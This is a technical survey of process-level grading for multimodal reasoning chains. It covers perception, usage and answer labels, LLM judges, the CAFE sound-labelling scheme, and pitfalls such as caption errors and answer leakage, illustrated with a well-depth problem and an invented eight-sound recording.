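# Process-level grading of model reasoning: scoring perception, use of evidence and final answers

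## Why grade the reasoning as well as the answer

Large language models, many of which now take in images and sound as well as text, usually write out some reasoning before or alongside their final answer to a question. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) use outcome grading, which ignores the chain of thought and reports only the share of final answers that are correct. Process-level grading scores the chain of thought too. A grader labels each step or claim in it, for example as "correct" or "not in the recording", and a formula turns the labels into scores.

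People can do this work, but it takes time and money. The grader is usually another language model instructed to assign the labels, called an LLM judge. The term comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which strong models matched human preferences between chatbot replies more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts matched each other. There is no reason to expect the same rate when the judge has to check whether a recording contains a barking dog, which is a different task from picking the better of two chat replies.

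A chain of thought is text the model produced, and it does not necessarily record how the model reached its answer. Grading the chain evaluates only that text. Finding out whether the evidence it cites affected the answer requires separate experiments.

### One question, four outcomes

*MMAR* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 questions about audio clips, includes a question about the depth of a well. A person drops a stone as they start to speak, and the sound of it landing arrives eight seconds later. The model has to choose between 0–100, 100–200, 200–300 and 300–400 metres.

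The eight seconds cover the stone's fall (T₁) and the sound's trip back up (T₂). The depth H equals ½gT₁², with g = 9.8 m/s², and also equals 340 × T₂, since sound travels at about 340 metres per second. Putting T₂ = 8 − T₁ into the second expression and setting the two equal gives a fall of about 7.2 seconds and a depth of about 260 metres. So a model needs one fact from the recording and has to use it properly. Here are four chains it might write.

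| Interval stated in the chain | What the chain does with it | Depth and choice | Outcome grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s (correct) | Allows for the fall and the returning sound | about 260 m, picks 200–300 | Right |
| 7.5 s (misperceived) | Allows for the fall and the returning sound | about 230 m, picks 200–300 | Right |
| 8 s (correct) | Treats all eight seconds as falling time | about 314 m, picks 300–400 | Wrong |
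| 6 s (misperceived) | Allows for the fall and the returning sound | about 150 m, picks 100–200 | Wrong |

Outcome grading gives full marks to the chain that was half a second off. It also gives a chain zero whether the measurement or the physics was bad, even if the other was perfect.

Each answer option spans 100 metres, so any time interval between roughly 7.0 and 8.7 seconds leads to the right one. An algebra mistake can also leave the answer in the right range. Ma and colleagues illustrate a reasoning error on this question with a chain that solves the equation wrongly and gets 206 metres. They list its answer as 100–200, but 206 is in the 200–300 range, so the faulty chain would have been scored as correct.

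Real reasoning chains do this too. *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) graded one chain on this same question against a written checklist. The chain put the delay at 2 to 2.5 seconds and still chose 200–300 metres. In a milder case from *AudioRSI* (2026), a model answers correctly but describes a continuous engine sound as a car idling, when the car was moving. In an image example from *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026), a model must say which of three game consoles is smallest. It correctly picks the middle one, just after writing that the middle one is larger than the others.

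The four rows do not cover every case. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that observed a speaker's accent carefully and reasoned sensibly from its observations, but got the answer wrong because it lacked a fact about how Indian English sounds. Graders differ on whether this counts as a failure to use the evidence, because they define that failure differently.

### Different failures, different repairs

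A developer who sees only that the model got the well problem wrong does not know what to fix. If the chain uses six seconds, the model needs a better audio encoder (the component that turns sound into something the language model can process) or more training on timing. More physics practice would not help, since the physics was correct. If the chain uses eight seconds but leaves out the time the sound takes to return, the model needs that physics practice rather than better hearing. The chain that reaches the right answer by luck is in some ways the worst, because developers who grade only outcomes won't learn that it needs repair, and training that rewards right answers will reward it.

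There is some evidence that hearing and reasoning can improve separately. Ma and colleagues split the task between two models, one writing a caption of the audio and the other reasoning from the caption alone. A better captioner raised accuracy on MMAR from 50.7% to 51.8%. A better reasoner, with the original captioner, raised it to 53.0%, and both changes together raised it to 54.4%. These are small differences on 1,000 questions, but the gains roughly add up, as one would expect if hearing and reasoning were separate bottlenecks.

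*Lost in Perception* (2026) uses a more direct test on physics and geometry problems. Models answer each question once with the image and once with a correct written description in its place. The difference between the two scores measures how much misperception lowers accuracy. Given only the question, five models still answered between 28% and 44% correctly on PhysUniBench, a physics benchmark. Some of those questions can presumably be answered from their text. Whether or not they can, a correct answer on this benchmark is poor evidence that the model read the diagram.

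Grading the reasoning also shows which kinds of error remain after training has reduced others. *ThinkWise* (2026) trains models to make better use of visual evidence, and its annotators sorted 200 errors from each model they compared. With the training, the share of errors due to misread images was 8.4 percentage points lower, and the share due to reasoning that had drifted away from the image was 6.1 points lower. The shares due to faulty reasoning from a correctly read image and to calculation slips were higher, by 5.9 and 8.5 points. Because these are shares of a fixed number of errors, the increases do not mean that the model had become worse at reasoning or arithmetic. They mean that more of the remaining errors were of kinds that further perception training would not fix.

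### Step labels and text metrics before 2025

Step-by-step grading began in mathematics, where steps are fairly easy to isolate and check. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems. It measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step, which it called trace error. A model trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of final answers wrong, and a model trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong, but their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%. Grading only the final answers would have shown almost none of this difference. The size of the difference is uncertain because the human raters did not agree very well. The 19.8% could be anything from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether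 both raters must object or only one.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 human labels (positive, negative or neutral) on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems. They used it to train a process reward model, which scores reasoning steps, and used the scores to pick the best of many attempted solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, this method found the right answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

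*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined how often solutions with right answers contain faulty reasoning. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error, if any, in each of 3,400 solutions. They did not mark later errors because steps that follow a mistake are hard to judge, as when a derivation applies valid rules to a wrong number. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a faulty step was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the MATH set that Lightman and colleagues had used, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024, which today's models far outperform, so the percentages are out of date. The more durable finding is that a right answer was the weakest evidence of correct steps on the hardest problems.

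Human labels on this scale are expensive, and parallel work tried to do without them. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) converts each step and each sentence of the problem into a vector that represents its meaning. It then finds the problem sentence most similar to each step and uses the average similarity to measure how faithful the chain is to its source. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) treats a chain as an informal proof. Its metrics estimate whether each step follows from its stated premises without contradicting the problem or earlier steps, and whether it makes the answer easier to predict. The whole chain receives the score of its weakest step.

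Both methods assume that the evidence is text, but the well example has no such text. The question mentions a stone and a speaker but gives no interval, so a chain that gives six seconds, one that gives eight, and one that invents a second stone all fit the question equally well and are equally coherent. Li and colleagues make this point about ROSCOE and ReCEval, and *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes it about text-only rationales in general. The problem is more the lack of a comparison with the input than the metrics themselves. A grader of audio or image reasoning needs either the input itself or a trustworthy written account of it.

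*ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended step-level labels to problems with images. Six experts labelled about 50,000 steps in models' solutions to science problems, using seven error types that separate misreading a figure from faulty reasoning, missing knowledge and calculation mistakes.

### How MMAR sorted its errors

Later work on audio builds on MMAR. Experts brainstormed questions that would need several steps of inference, then used a language model to help arrange the ideas into four layers, from raw acoustic signal to cultural knowledge. Annotators searched internet videos for clips, about 20 seconds long on average, and wrote a question, an answer and a chain of thought for each. A language model polished the chains and supplied wrong answer options. One person wrote each question, another corrected it and a third reviewed it, and the team threw out any question that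 failed more than two rounds of inspection.

MMAR includes carefully written reasoning chains, but its original scoring did not use them. The scoring script removes a model's reasoning and checks only the option the model picked.

Ma and colleagues sorted 100 wrong answers from a single model, Audio-Reasoner, by cause, working by hand. Perceptual errors accounted for 37%, reasoning errors for 20% and missing knowledge for 9%. The remaining 34%, labeled "other", included misread instructions, output that broke down, and reasoning chains that supported one option while the model chose another.

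With only 100 cases, the 37% could easily be 28% or 46%. The categories are also less distinct than they look. Ma and colleagues count the chain that leaves out the returning sound as a knowledge error, but someone else might well call it bad reasoning. Their error analysis also covered only wrong answers, so it missed any lucky guesses. Audio-Reasoner scored 36.8% on MMAR, where random guessing gets 29.3%. If we crudely assume that each of its answers was either reliably correct or a random guess, about 26 of those 36.8 points came from luck.

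Other teams have sorted errors in much the same way for college-level questions with images (*MMMU*, 2023), audio (*MMAU*, 2024), and everyday scenes that span several pictures (*MMR-Life*, 2026).

| Benchmark | Model and sample | Perception | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MMMU* | GPT-4V, 150 errors | 35% | 26% | 29% |
| *MMAU* | Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, 500 cases | 55% | 18% | small |
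| *MMAU* | Gemini Pro 1.5, 500 cases | 64% | 11% | small |
| *MMAR* | Audio-Reasoner, 100 errors | 37% | 20% | 9% |
| *MMR-Life* | GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, 140 errors each | 12% | 32% | 17% |

Perception is the larger problem in the audio rows, and reasoning is the larger problem for the strongest models on everyday images. *MMMU-Pro* (2024), a harder version of MMMU, likewise found that reasoning made up 46% of GPT-4o's errors. The five rows differ in models, tasks and category definitions, so they don't establish a general rule. If anything, they suggest that the mix of errors has to be measured separately for each model and task.

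Another limit of sorting whole answers by hand is that each failure usually gets one label, even though a single chain can contain both a misheard sound and a misused one. Zhao and colleagues therefore label every step, in chains with right answers as well as wrong ones. Of 23,497 steps from six audio models, 41% were wrong. About three quarters of the wrong steps misreported the audio (which sounds occurred, what they were like, what someone said, or when), while 8.6% were errors of logic. Most of the rest based a conclusion on audio evidence that did not support it, which is hard to classify as an error of either hearing or logic. Mao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Scaling Fails*, cite MMAR's error analysis as a sign that models both mishear and misuse sounds, and have an LLM judge count the two kinds of error separately, one sound event at a time.

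## Defining the perception, usage and answer labels

### Labelling a chain, a step or a sound

A label can apply to the whole reasoning chain, one step of it, or one piece of evidence it mentions, such as a barking dog. This choice limits which mistakes a grader can record.

Whole-chain labels take the least work to produce. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses them for 1,997 chains about images, and each label names the kind of error in the chain. One label is enough because GPT-5 inserted exactly one error into each chain. Chains that models write on their own can contain several errors, and a whole-chain label does not show where they are.

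Zhao and colleagues label reasoning step by step. Because reasoning about audio rarely comes in numbered lines, a language model first splits each chain into steps without changing the wording. It groups several observations from one pass through the recording into a single step, with a target of 5 to 12 steps for most chains. A step that lists four sounds and gets one wrong therefore receives one label, which doesn't record that the other three were correct. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, explicitly gives no partial credit to a unit with an incorrect necessary part. Labeling by step works well for errors of logic, since an inference usually fills a step, but poorly for omissions, because a chain that never mentions a sound it needed has no obvious step to mark.

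Mao and colleagues label every sound that the chain mentions, so a sentence that mentions four sounds gets four labels. Their framework, CAFE (Comprehensive Audio Fidelity Evaluation), also compares those sounds with a list of the ones the question requires to find omissions. However, reasoning between the sounds has no label of its own. In the well problem, a chain can time the splash correctly and set up the right equation but make an algebra mistake. The judge then has to either count the mistake against the splash or ignore it.

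A step often contains both an observation and an inference, as in "a dog is barking, so the family must be out". In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) give such a step two labels, one for its facts and one for its logic. Annotators assume the facts are true when they label the logic, and assume the logic holds when they label the facts. Different people can assign the two labels. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) also treats grounding in the input and validity of inference as separate criteria, and one step can fail both. A scheme that allows only one label per step needs a rule for which error takes priority.

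### CAFE's five labels

CAFE's judge uses a caption of the recording, the question, the correct answer and the chain. It lists the sounds in the recording and the sounds that the question requires, then sorts the sounds mentioned in the chain. The paper and the judge's prompt define the labels slightly differently.

| Label | Definition in the paper | Condition in the judge's prompt |
|---|---|---|
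| Matched | Real, correctly identified and used to address the question | Required, and used effectively to reach the answer |
| Hallucinated | Invented or misidentified | Absent from the recording, or a real sound taken for an absent one |
| Misused | Real, but used illogically, leading to a wrong conclusion | Real but not required, and used to support a conclusion or a source of confusion |
| Missed | Required, but left out of the reasoning | Required, but not among the matched sounds |
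| Neutral | Real and mentioned, but irrelevant to the outcome | Real but not required, and mentioned only as background or dismissed as irrelevant |

A hallucinated sound is a perception error, a misused sound is a usage error, and a missed sound is an omission. Mao and colleagues do not count neutral mentions, such as a passing reference to wind, as errors.

The paper and the prompt define "misused" differently. Under the paper's definition, a chain can misuse any real sound, but the prompt limits misuse to sounds that the question does not require. In the prompt's example, a model hears a bird and concludes that the setting is a forest, when other sounds indicate a park.

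Suppose instead that a chain identifies a required sound correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The sound counts as missed, alongside sounds the chain never mentioned, because the prompt defines missed sounds as all required sounds that are not matched. The judge is also supposed to list every mentioned sound as matched, hallucinated, misused or neutral, but this sound fits none of those lists. It is not matched because the chain did not use it effectively, it is not hallucinated because it is real, and the prompt excludes required sounds from the misused and neutral lists.

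One example is the reasoning chain for the well problem that treats all eight seconds as falling time. It gives the correct time for the splash, but a judge following the prompt literally would record the splash as missed.

Mao and colleagues report omission rates above 40% for eight of the twelve existing models they tested. An unknown share of these omissions may be sounds that the models detected but then reasoned about badly. A developer who assumed that every omission was a failure to detect a sound would work on the models' perception. Some judges may also have ignored the wording and labelled such sounds "misused", which would make the rates harder to interpret.

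The repair is to ask how the chain used a sound before asking whether the question required it. For each sound in the chain, the judge would go through these questions in order:

1. Is the sound in the recording, and does the chain identify it correctly? If not, it is hallucinated.
2. Does the chain draw a conclusion from it that it does not support? If so, it is misused, whether or not the question requires it.
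3. Does the question require it, and does the chain use it? If so, it is matched.
4. Any sound still without a label is neutral.

The judge then marks as missed any required sound that is neither matched nor misused. If the chain mentions a required sound but never uses it, the judge records it twice, as neutral for the mention and as missed for the requirement. Because required sounds can now be matched, misused or missed, the formula for the omission rate also has to change.

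The new order also fixes a smaller problem. In the original prompt, using a sound that is not on the required list to support a conclusion counts as misuse, even if the sound does support it. A chain therefore loses marks for using good evidence that the judge did not list. Under the revised questions, such a sound is neutral. *HOLogicBench* has a separate label for reasoning that is valid but absent from the reference.

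"Correctly identified" in question 1 also needs a careful definition, because the prompt treats a misidentification as an error only if the wrongly named sound is absent from the whole recording. A chain that mistakes thunder for a lorry would pass if a lorry drove past later. The well chain, which puts the splash at six seconds, names a real sound but gives it the wrong time. The judge should check the sound at the moment the chain refers to, along with any property the chain relies on, such as its timing or who is speaking. "Misperceived" would then be a clearer label than "hallucinated", since it also covers a real sound placed at the wrong time.

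### An invented example with eight sounds

In an invented example, a recording comes with the question "How many people are in the room?", and the correct answer is four. A woman talks, a man laughs, a child sings and somebody snores throughout. A newsreader speaks on the television, a microwave beeps, a clock ticks and rain hits the window.

A model writes: "A woman is talking, a man laughs and a child sings. I also hear a newsreader, which makes four people. A dog barks. The doorbell rings, but nobody comes in. There is a clock and some rain. The answer is four."

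| Sound | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Woman talking | Matched | She is in the room, and the chain counts her |
| Man laughing | Matched | He is in the room, and the chain counts him |
| Child singing | Matched | The child is in the room, and the chain counts them |
| Dog barking | Hallucinated | The recording contains no dog |
| Doorbell | Hallucinated | The sound is the microwave, and no doorbell rings |
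| Newsreader | Misused | The voice is real, but it comes from the television |
| Clock | Neutral | It is real, and the chain concludes nothing from it |
| Rain | Neutral | It is real, and the chain concludes nothing from it |
| Snoring (not in the chain) | Missed | The sleeper is the fourth person |

The chain mentions eight sounds: three matched, two hallucinated, one misused and two neutral. The question requires four sounds, and the chain missed one of them. The answer is still right because the chain counted the newsreader instead of the sleeper.

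The label for the newsreader error depends on the chain's wording. The model correctly describes the voice as a newsreader's but then counts the newsreader as a person in the room, which is a usage error. If the model had written "a second man is talking near the window", that would be a perception error, and the label would be "hallucinated". The model might have made the same mistake internally in both cases, but the grader has only the text.

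A longer version of the chain adds the sentence "Someone is snoring, so the man who was laughing has fallen asleep." The model has correctly identified the snoring, which is a required sound, but its inference is wrong because the laughter and the snoring overlap. Under the original prompt, the counts do not change: three matched, two hallucinated, one misused, two neutral and one missed. The judge would give the same grades to a model that missed the snoring and to one that detected it but drew a bad inference. Under the revised questions, the longer chain has nine mentions, two of them misused, and no missed sounds.

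### Other error types

Zhao and colleagues sort wrong steps into six types. The last column gives the nearest equivalent in terms of perception and usage.

| Type | What the step gets wrong | Share of wrong steps | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Whether a sound, voice or speaker is present | 32% | Perception |
| Acoustic attribute | Pitch, volume, emotion, instrument, distance and so on | 27% | Perception |
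| Semantic | What someone said or sang | 12% | Perception |
| Temporal | Order, timing or duration | 5% | Mostly perception |
| Cross-modal binding | Which speaker, event or answer the evidence bears on, or whether it supports the conclusion | 15% | Usage |
| Reasoning | The inference itself, from mostly correct observations | 9% | Usage |

The four perception types help in deciding how to fix a model, since one that mishears words needs different training from one that loses track of time. The temporal type also includes errors that aren't perceptual, because the annotators use it for any false claim about time, even one caused by bad arithmetic on a correctly heard interval.

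Binding errors are the hardest to classify. *CrossPanel* (2026), a study of how models read scientific figures, describes a model that was asked about mice but picked the human group, then read the plot for that group correctly. On another question, the model found the right material but gave the temperature range for a change in it as 150–200°C instead of 200–230°C. Only the second error is a misreading. If the perception label only requires the reported value to appear in the figure, the first answer would pass, so the grader also has to check that the value belongs to what the question was about.

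Shi and colleagues sort errors into four categories, and would probably call the mouse mistake a question comprehension error, since their examples include answering about Bob when the question is about Alice. Visual perception errors cover misread text, colours, positions and chart values. Reasoning errors cover faulty arithmetic or logic applied to correctly read facts. Knowledge deployment errors are wrong facts or misapplied formulas from outside the image. The error described earlier, in which a model lacked a fact about Indian English, fits this last category.

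Knowledge errors make up 44% of the benchmark and reasoning errors 12%, but these shares reflect which errors GPT-5 inserted and which survived checking, not how often models make each kind of error. Experts inspected 10,000 candidate chains and discarded some, including any whose error could plausibly fit more than one category. A further quality check left 1,997. A grader of ordinary chains cannot discard the ambiguous ones, so it needs rules for which category takes priority, which Shi and colleagues did not need.

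*Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) divides usage further, separating failures to reason about what is in an image from later slips in arithmetic or symbol manipulation. *Lost in Perception* moves the boundary between perception and reasoning to the point where identification ends and derivation begins. Identification includes recognising the scientific principles that a diagram depicts, so a wrong account of the diagram's physics counts as a perception error, although most people would call it a gap in knowledge. Misunderstanding the question counts as a reasoning error.

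As a result, one mistake can have several names. The table below lists the labels that each set of definitions seems to give the well chain that reports eight seconds and treats all of it as falling time. Two of the schemes are for images, so their rows apply the definitions by analogy.

| Definitions | Label |
|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, in the paper | Misused |
| Mao and colleagues, in the judge's prompt | Missed |
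| Zhao and colleagues | Temporal |
| Shi and colleagues | Knowledge deployment |
| *Lost in Perception* | Conceptual misapplication, a reasoning error |

So the definitions have to come with any error percentages, preferably with a few borderline cases like this one already decided.

### Errors that later steps inherit

A grader labeling individual steps has to decide how to label valid reasoning from a false premise. In a simple example from Jacovi and colleagues, a model is asked whether California or Texas has more people. It writes that Texas has 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, so Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the comparison follows from the stated figures.

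Jacovi and colleagues label facts and logic separately, so they mark the comparison as logically correct and attribute the error to the figure. But if a step is illogical, they treat the logic of the steps that follow from it as undefined.

Zhao and colleagues give each step only one label. Under their rule, a step after an error is wrong only if it adds a new error, treats the earlier false claim as fact, or reinforces the mistaken reasoning. A step that merely restates the reasoning so far is still correct. The Texas comparison treats a false figure as fact, so it would be labelled wrong.

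An inherited error keeps the type of the original. If one step reports a barking dog that isn't in the audio and a later step bases its answer on the dog, both are existence errors. Calling the later step a reasoning error would hide that the mistake began in perception. But one misheard sound can produce several wrong steps. The shares in the table of six types count steps, so an unknown part of the 32% for existence errors consists of repeats of earlier mistakes.

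Zhao and colleagues' annotation prompt adds the condition that a false claim counts as an error only if a later step toward the answer relies on it or it appears in the final answer. The dog in the living-room example affects neither, so a step that mentioned only the dog would be "correct" under this rule, while CAFE's judge would call the dog hallucinated. Both rules are defensible, the first for finding what caused the wrong answers and the second for checking whether the model reports sounds accurately.

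In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, by contrast, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) mark the first false claim in a physics solution, even if it is harmless or later corrected. If step 2 uses a height of 2R where the problem states R, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer, they label step 2. They chose this rule to avoid asking annotators which error mattered most, a judgement they considered less reliable.

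The pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues suggests that even the simpler question is hard. Six annotators graded 18 difficult physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step of the first error. The annotators also labelled the type of error. About three quarters of those judgements fell into two categories, and the researchers dropped the field. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to test a list of error types on real chains before relying on it.

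There are two other ways to handle inherited errors. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards every step after the first wrong one, for much the same reason that *ProcessBench* left later errors unmarked. This keeps the labels clean but loses any new mistakes in later steps. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on long data analyses, gives inherited errors their own label, "cascade error". The judge may use it only if the current task relied on the incorrect earlier result, shows no obvious new mistake, and would probably have been correct or nearly correct with that result fixed.

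A separate mark for inherited errors seems best for most graders. The judge records the type of the original error and whether the current step introduced or inherited it. Anyone using the labels can then count either original errors or affected steps.

### Perception and usage in text sources

When the source is a document, perception means correctly reporting what a passage states, and usage means drawing correct inferences from it. In the population example, checking the Texas figure against a passage falls under perception, and comparing the two figures falls under usage.

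*SAFE* (2026), a framework for checking answers that draw on several passages, turns this into a short list of checks. For a step that reports a fact, it checks whether the step contradicts the passage, whether the fact is in the passage, and whether the step claims that information is missing when the passage contains it. For a step that draws a conclusion, it checks whether the calculation, comparison or inference is valid.

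*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) derives a similar division from observed errors. A language model criticised tens of thousands of reasoning steps in its own words, software grouped about 30,000 of the criticisms by similarity, and the researchers merged the groups into eight categories. Four concern evidence: unsupported claims, contradictions of the source, facts attached to the wrong person or thing, and overlooked evidence. The other four concern inference: reversed logic, misreading which claim an argument makes, broken rules, and conclusions that go further than the premises allow.

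The division between evidence errors and inference errors largely follows the type of question. Nearly all the errors on questions about Wikipedia passages involved evidence, and nearly all those on logic-exam questions involved inference, so the judge chooses only from the four categories for that type of question. A bad inference from two correctly reported Wikipedia facts therefore has to be labeled "unsupported claim". Misreading an argument's conclusion counts as an inference error, though it could equally count as misreporting the passage. To score perception and usage separately, a grader should have both sets of labels available for every question.

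Omissions are common with text too. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) examined 2,758 answers marked wrong from a system that chooses which paragraphs to read. In 1,248 cases the system had skipped at least one paragraph that the question required, which is a clear omission. In the other 1,510 it had read every required paragraph, but these are not all usage errors, because a system can open the right paragraph and still misreport what is in it.

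A scanned page adds another stage, since the model has to read the characters before it can report the passage. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on text shown as images. One model solved 43% of a set of grade-school maths problems in this form, but 88% when it first transcribed the image and then worked from its own transcript, so it must have been able to read most of the problems. The paper also found that models often skipped the reasoning when the problem came as an image. Another model's responses averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images, which leaves very little reasoning to label. Labelling all these failures as misreadings would be a mistake.

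### The answer label

The answer label is the outcome grade, and the judge should assign it independently of the other labels. On a multiple-choice question it applies to the option the model picked, even if the reasoning supports a different one.

Open-ended answers need a rule for what counts as a match. Strict text matching is too harsh because it can reject correct answers that are worded differently. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* used it, so some of those 2,758 answers marked wrong may be correct. Yeadon and colleagues accept any algebraically equivalent form but not a match that comes from excessive rounding, so an answer of 0.18 does not automatically match a correct value of 0.175.

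Of their 237 physics solutions, 130 had a right answer and no reasoning error, 24 had a right answer with an error somewhere in the reasoning, and 83 had a wrong answer with an error that the graders could locate. Under CAFE's labels, a wrong answer will not always come with a perception or usage error, because a model can identify and use every required sound correctly and still get the answer wrong through an arithmetic slip or a missing fact. A judge that assumes there must be one will report an error that isn't there.

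## Preparing the reference and instructing the judge

A judge can compare a reasoning chain with the recording, a caption, a worked solution, the correct answer or a rubric, and most graders supply several of these. A mistake in any of them can lead to a wrong label, and the label won't show which one contained the mistake.

### A caption in place of the recording

CAFE works in two stages, and Mao and colleagues use Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model that accepts audio, for both. In the first stage, Gemini captions the recording. They prompt it for a continuous, chronological account of the sounds that includes their duration and changes in intensity and separates foreground from background. In the second stage, Gemini acts as the judge and assigns the five labels from text alone, without access to the recording.

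The second prompt presents the caption as the ground truth and as a complete list of the sounds in the audio. So if the caption omits a real sound, the judge has to label that sound hallucinated in any chain that mentions it.

If the caption in the living-room example leaves out the ticking clock, the clock's label changes from neutral to hallucinated, even though the model identified it correctly. The chain now has three hallucinated sounds instead of two. A model that detects sounds better than the captioner would lose marks for doing so.

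Leaving the snoring out of the caption does more damage. That leaves a woman, a man, a child and a newsreader, and the judge is given four people as the correct answer. When it identifies the sounds needed to reach that answer, it may well count the newsreader as the fourth person. The chain's real mistake, counting the television, would then be labelled a match, and no label would record the missing sleeper. The longer version of the chain, which mentions the snoring, would get a hallucination label for it.

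The judge can also miss a hallucination when the captioner makes the same error. If the captioner and the chain both invent a dog, the judge labels the dog a neutral mention. This is more likely when the captioner and the tested model tend to make the same mistakes, and one of the tested models, Gemini-2.5-Flash, comes from the captioner's family. The judge labelled 19.3% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's sounds hallucinated, against 17.2% of GPT-4o-Audio's, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but two figures can't rule it out.

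Using one model for both stages adds to the problem. If Gemini tends to mistake a microwave's beep for a doorbell, it will probably also rate a doorbell as plausible when judging from its own caption. When Mao and colleagues tried GPT-5 as the judge, the share of sounds labelled as matched changed by less than 2.1 percentage points, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. This is reassuring about the second stage, but both judges presumably used the same captions, so the comparison provides little evidence about errors from the first stage. The main evidence on those errors is a human check of 100 instances.

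Research on code provides some evidence of what happens when a judge writes its own reference. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,069 cases in which three automatic evaluators disagreed with experts about whether reasoning about code was correct. One evaluator compares the reasoning with a reference that it wrote itself. In 97.3% of the disagreements this caused, faulty reasoning received a high score, compared with 66% of all 1,069 cases. A language model diagnosed the causes, and people confirmed 61 of the 65 diagnoses they checked. An error that occurs in both the reference and the reasoning looks like agreement, and the same should be true of captions.

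*Beyond Output Correctness* recommends using evidence from an independent source, and its evaluator lets the judge check technical claims on the web. For a recording, the closest equivalent is a captioner from a different model family or a person who listens to the clip.

A caption can also be accurate but too vague. CAFE's captioning prompt does not include the question, so a caption for the well recording might mention "a splash several seconds later", which fits a delay of eight, 7.5 or six seconds. Showing the captioner the question would help, but could bias the caption toward what the question suggests. One compromise is to have the captioner write a general caption first, then ask it for specific details, such as times and exact words, without showing it the answer options.

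### When the judge knows the correct answer

CAFE shows the judge the correct answer, with good reason. The judge has to list the sounds needed to answer the question, which is hard without knowing the answer. A judge that can't solve the question may also accept a fluent but bad argument. But showing the answer is a problem for the usage labels, which the judge assigns at the same time.

In the prompt's example of misuse, the model sees a bird and infers a forest, but the correct answer is a park. If the correct answer had been a forest, the inference would be just as weak, since parks have birds too, but the judge could easily label the bird as used effectively because the answer was right. The same could happen with the well chain whose algebra mistake still gives a depth in the correct range, because a judge given the range may not check the algebra carefully.

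Mao and colleagues grouped chains by length and found that the share of sounds labelled "matched" rose and fell with the accuracy of the answers, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.91 for four open models. They conclude that poor perception makes reasoning worse. Some of the correlation may come from the labelling, because a judge that sees a wrong answer is less likely to decide that the model used a sound effectively. Measuring how much would require relabelling the same chains with the answer hidden.

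*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far to trust a model's answer to a text question. A judge decides whether the final answer is right. In a separate stage, the judge labels each reasoning step by whether the context supports it, whether it is coherent with earlier steps, and whether it helps support the conclusion. Another program, the calibrator, adjusts the model's confidence using several kinds of evidence about the reasoning, including the share of steps that passed. The calibrator never receives the verdict on the answer, because that is what it has to predict.

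That rule keeps the answer verdict out of the calibrator's inputs, but the step labels can still reflect the verdict if the judge has the correct answer when it assigns them. Yu and colleagues write that the judge receives "only task inputs and generated text", which would exclude the correct answer. Even then, a capable judge can often work out the answer itself.

Their results are consistent with leakage. They report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the system's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. On HotpotQA, where the same judge graded both answers and steps, the evidence about the reasoning reduced the score from 0.157 to 0.049. On StrategyQA, where exact matching decided whether a yes-or-no answer was right, the score fell only from 0.111 to 0.109. The larger drop on HotpotQA might also have other causes, since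 they trained the system on that dataset and the evidence includes more than step labels.

It is probably safest to do the work in separate passes. First, before anyone looks at a chain, a person or a model that knows the answer lists the required sounds once for each question. CAFE's judge makes a new list for every chain, so two models that answer the same question may face different requirements. In the second pass, the judge labels perception and usage without seeing the correct answer or the chain's final answer. It then grades the final answer and looks for omissions.

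### Rubrics drafted by a model

A rubric can replace some of the judge's discretion with specific questions. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MM-THEBench*, prepared rubrics for 1,340 questions about images and videos. Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a step-by-step solution to each question, and people corrected the drafts. This took about 120 hours, or a little over five minutes per question. Gemini then turned each corrected solution into yes-or-no items, such as whether the model correctly read an image's title. (MMAR-Rubrics, the checklist method used in the Interspeech challenge, starts from human-written chains instead.)

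Each item belongs to a category and carries points for its difficulty. Every rubric also contains the same three base items, which set the scale for the others:

| Category | Average points for question-specific items | Base item | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 4.4 | None | 0 |
| Perception | 9.4 | Uses the image or video consistently and accurately | 6 |
| Reasoning | 15.6 | Has no gaps or contradictions | 8 |
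| Reasoning | (same items as above) | Is sufficient to support the final answer | 9 |

On an average question, the base items account for 39% of the perception points and 52% of the reasoning points. So about half of the reasoning score comes from two broad judgements of the kind that specific items are supposed to replace. A model can also lose points twice for the same mistake, once on the specific item and once on a base item.

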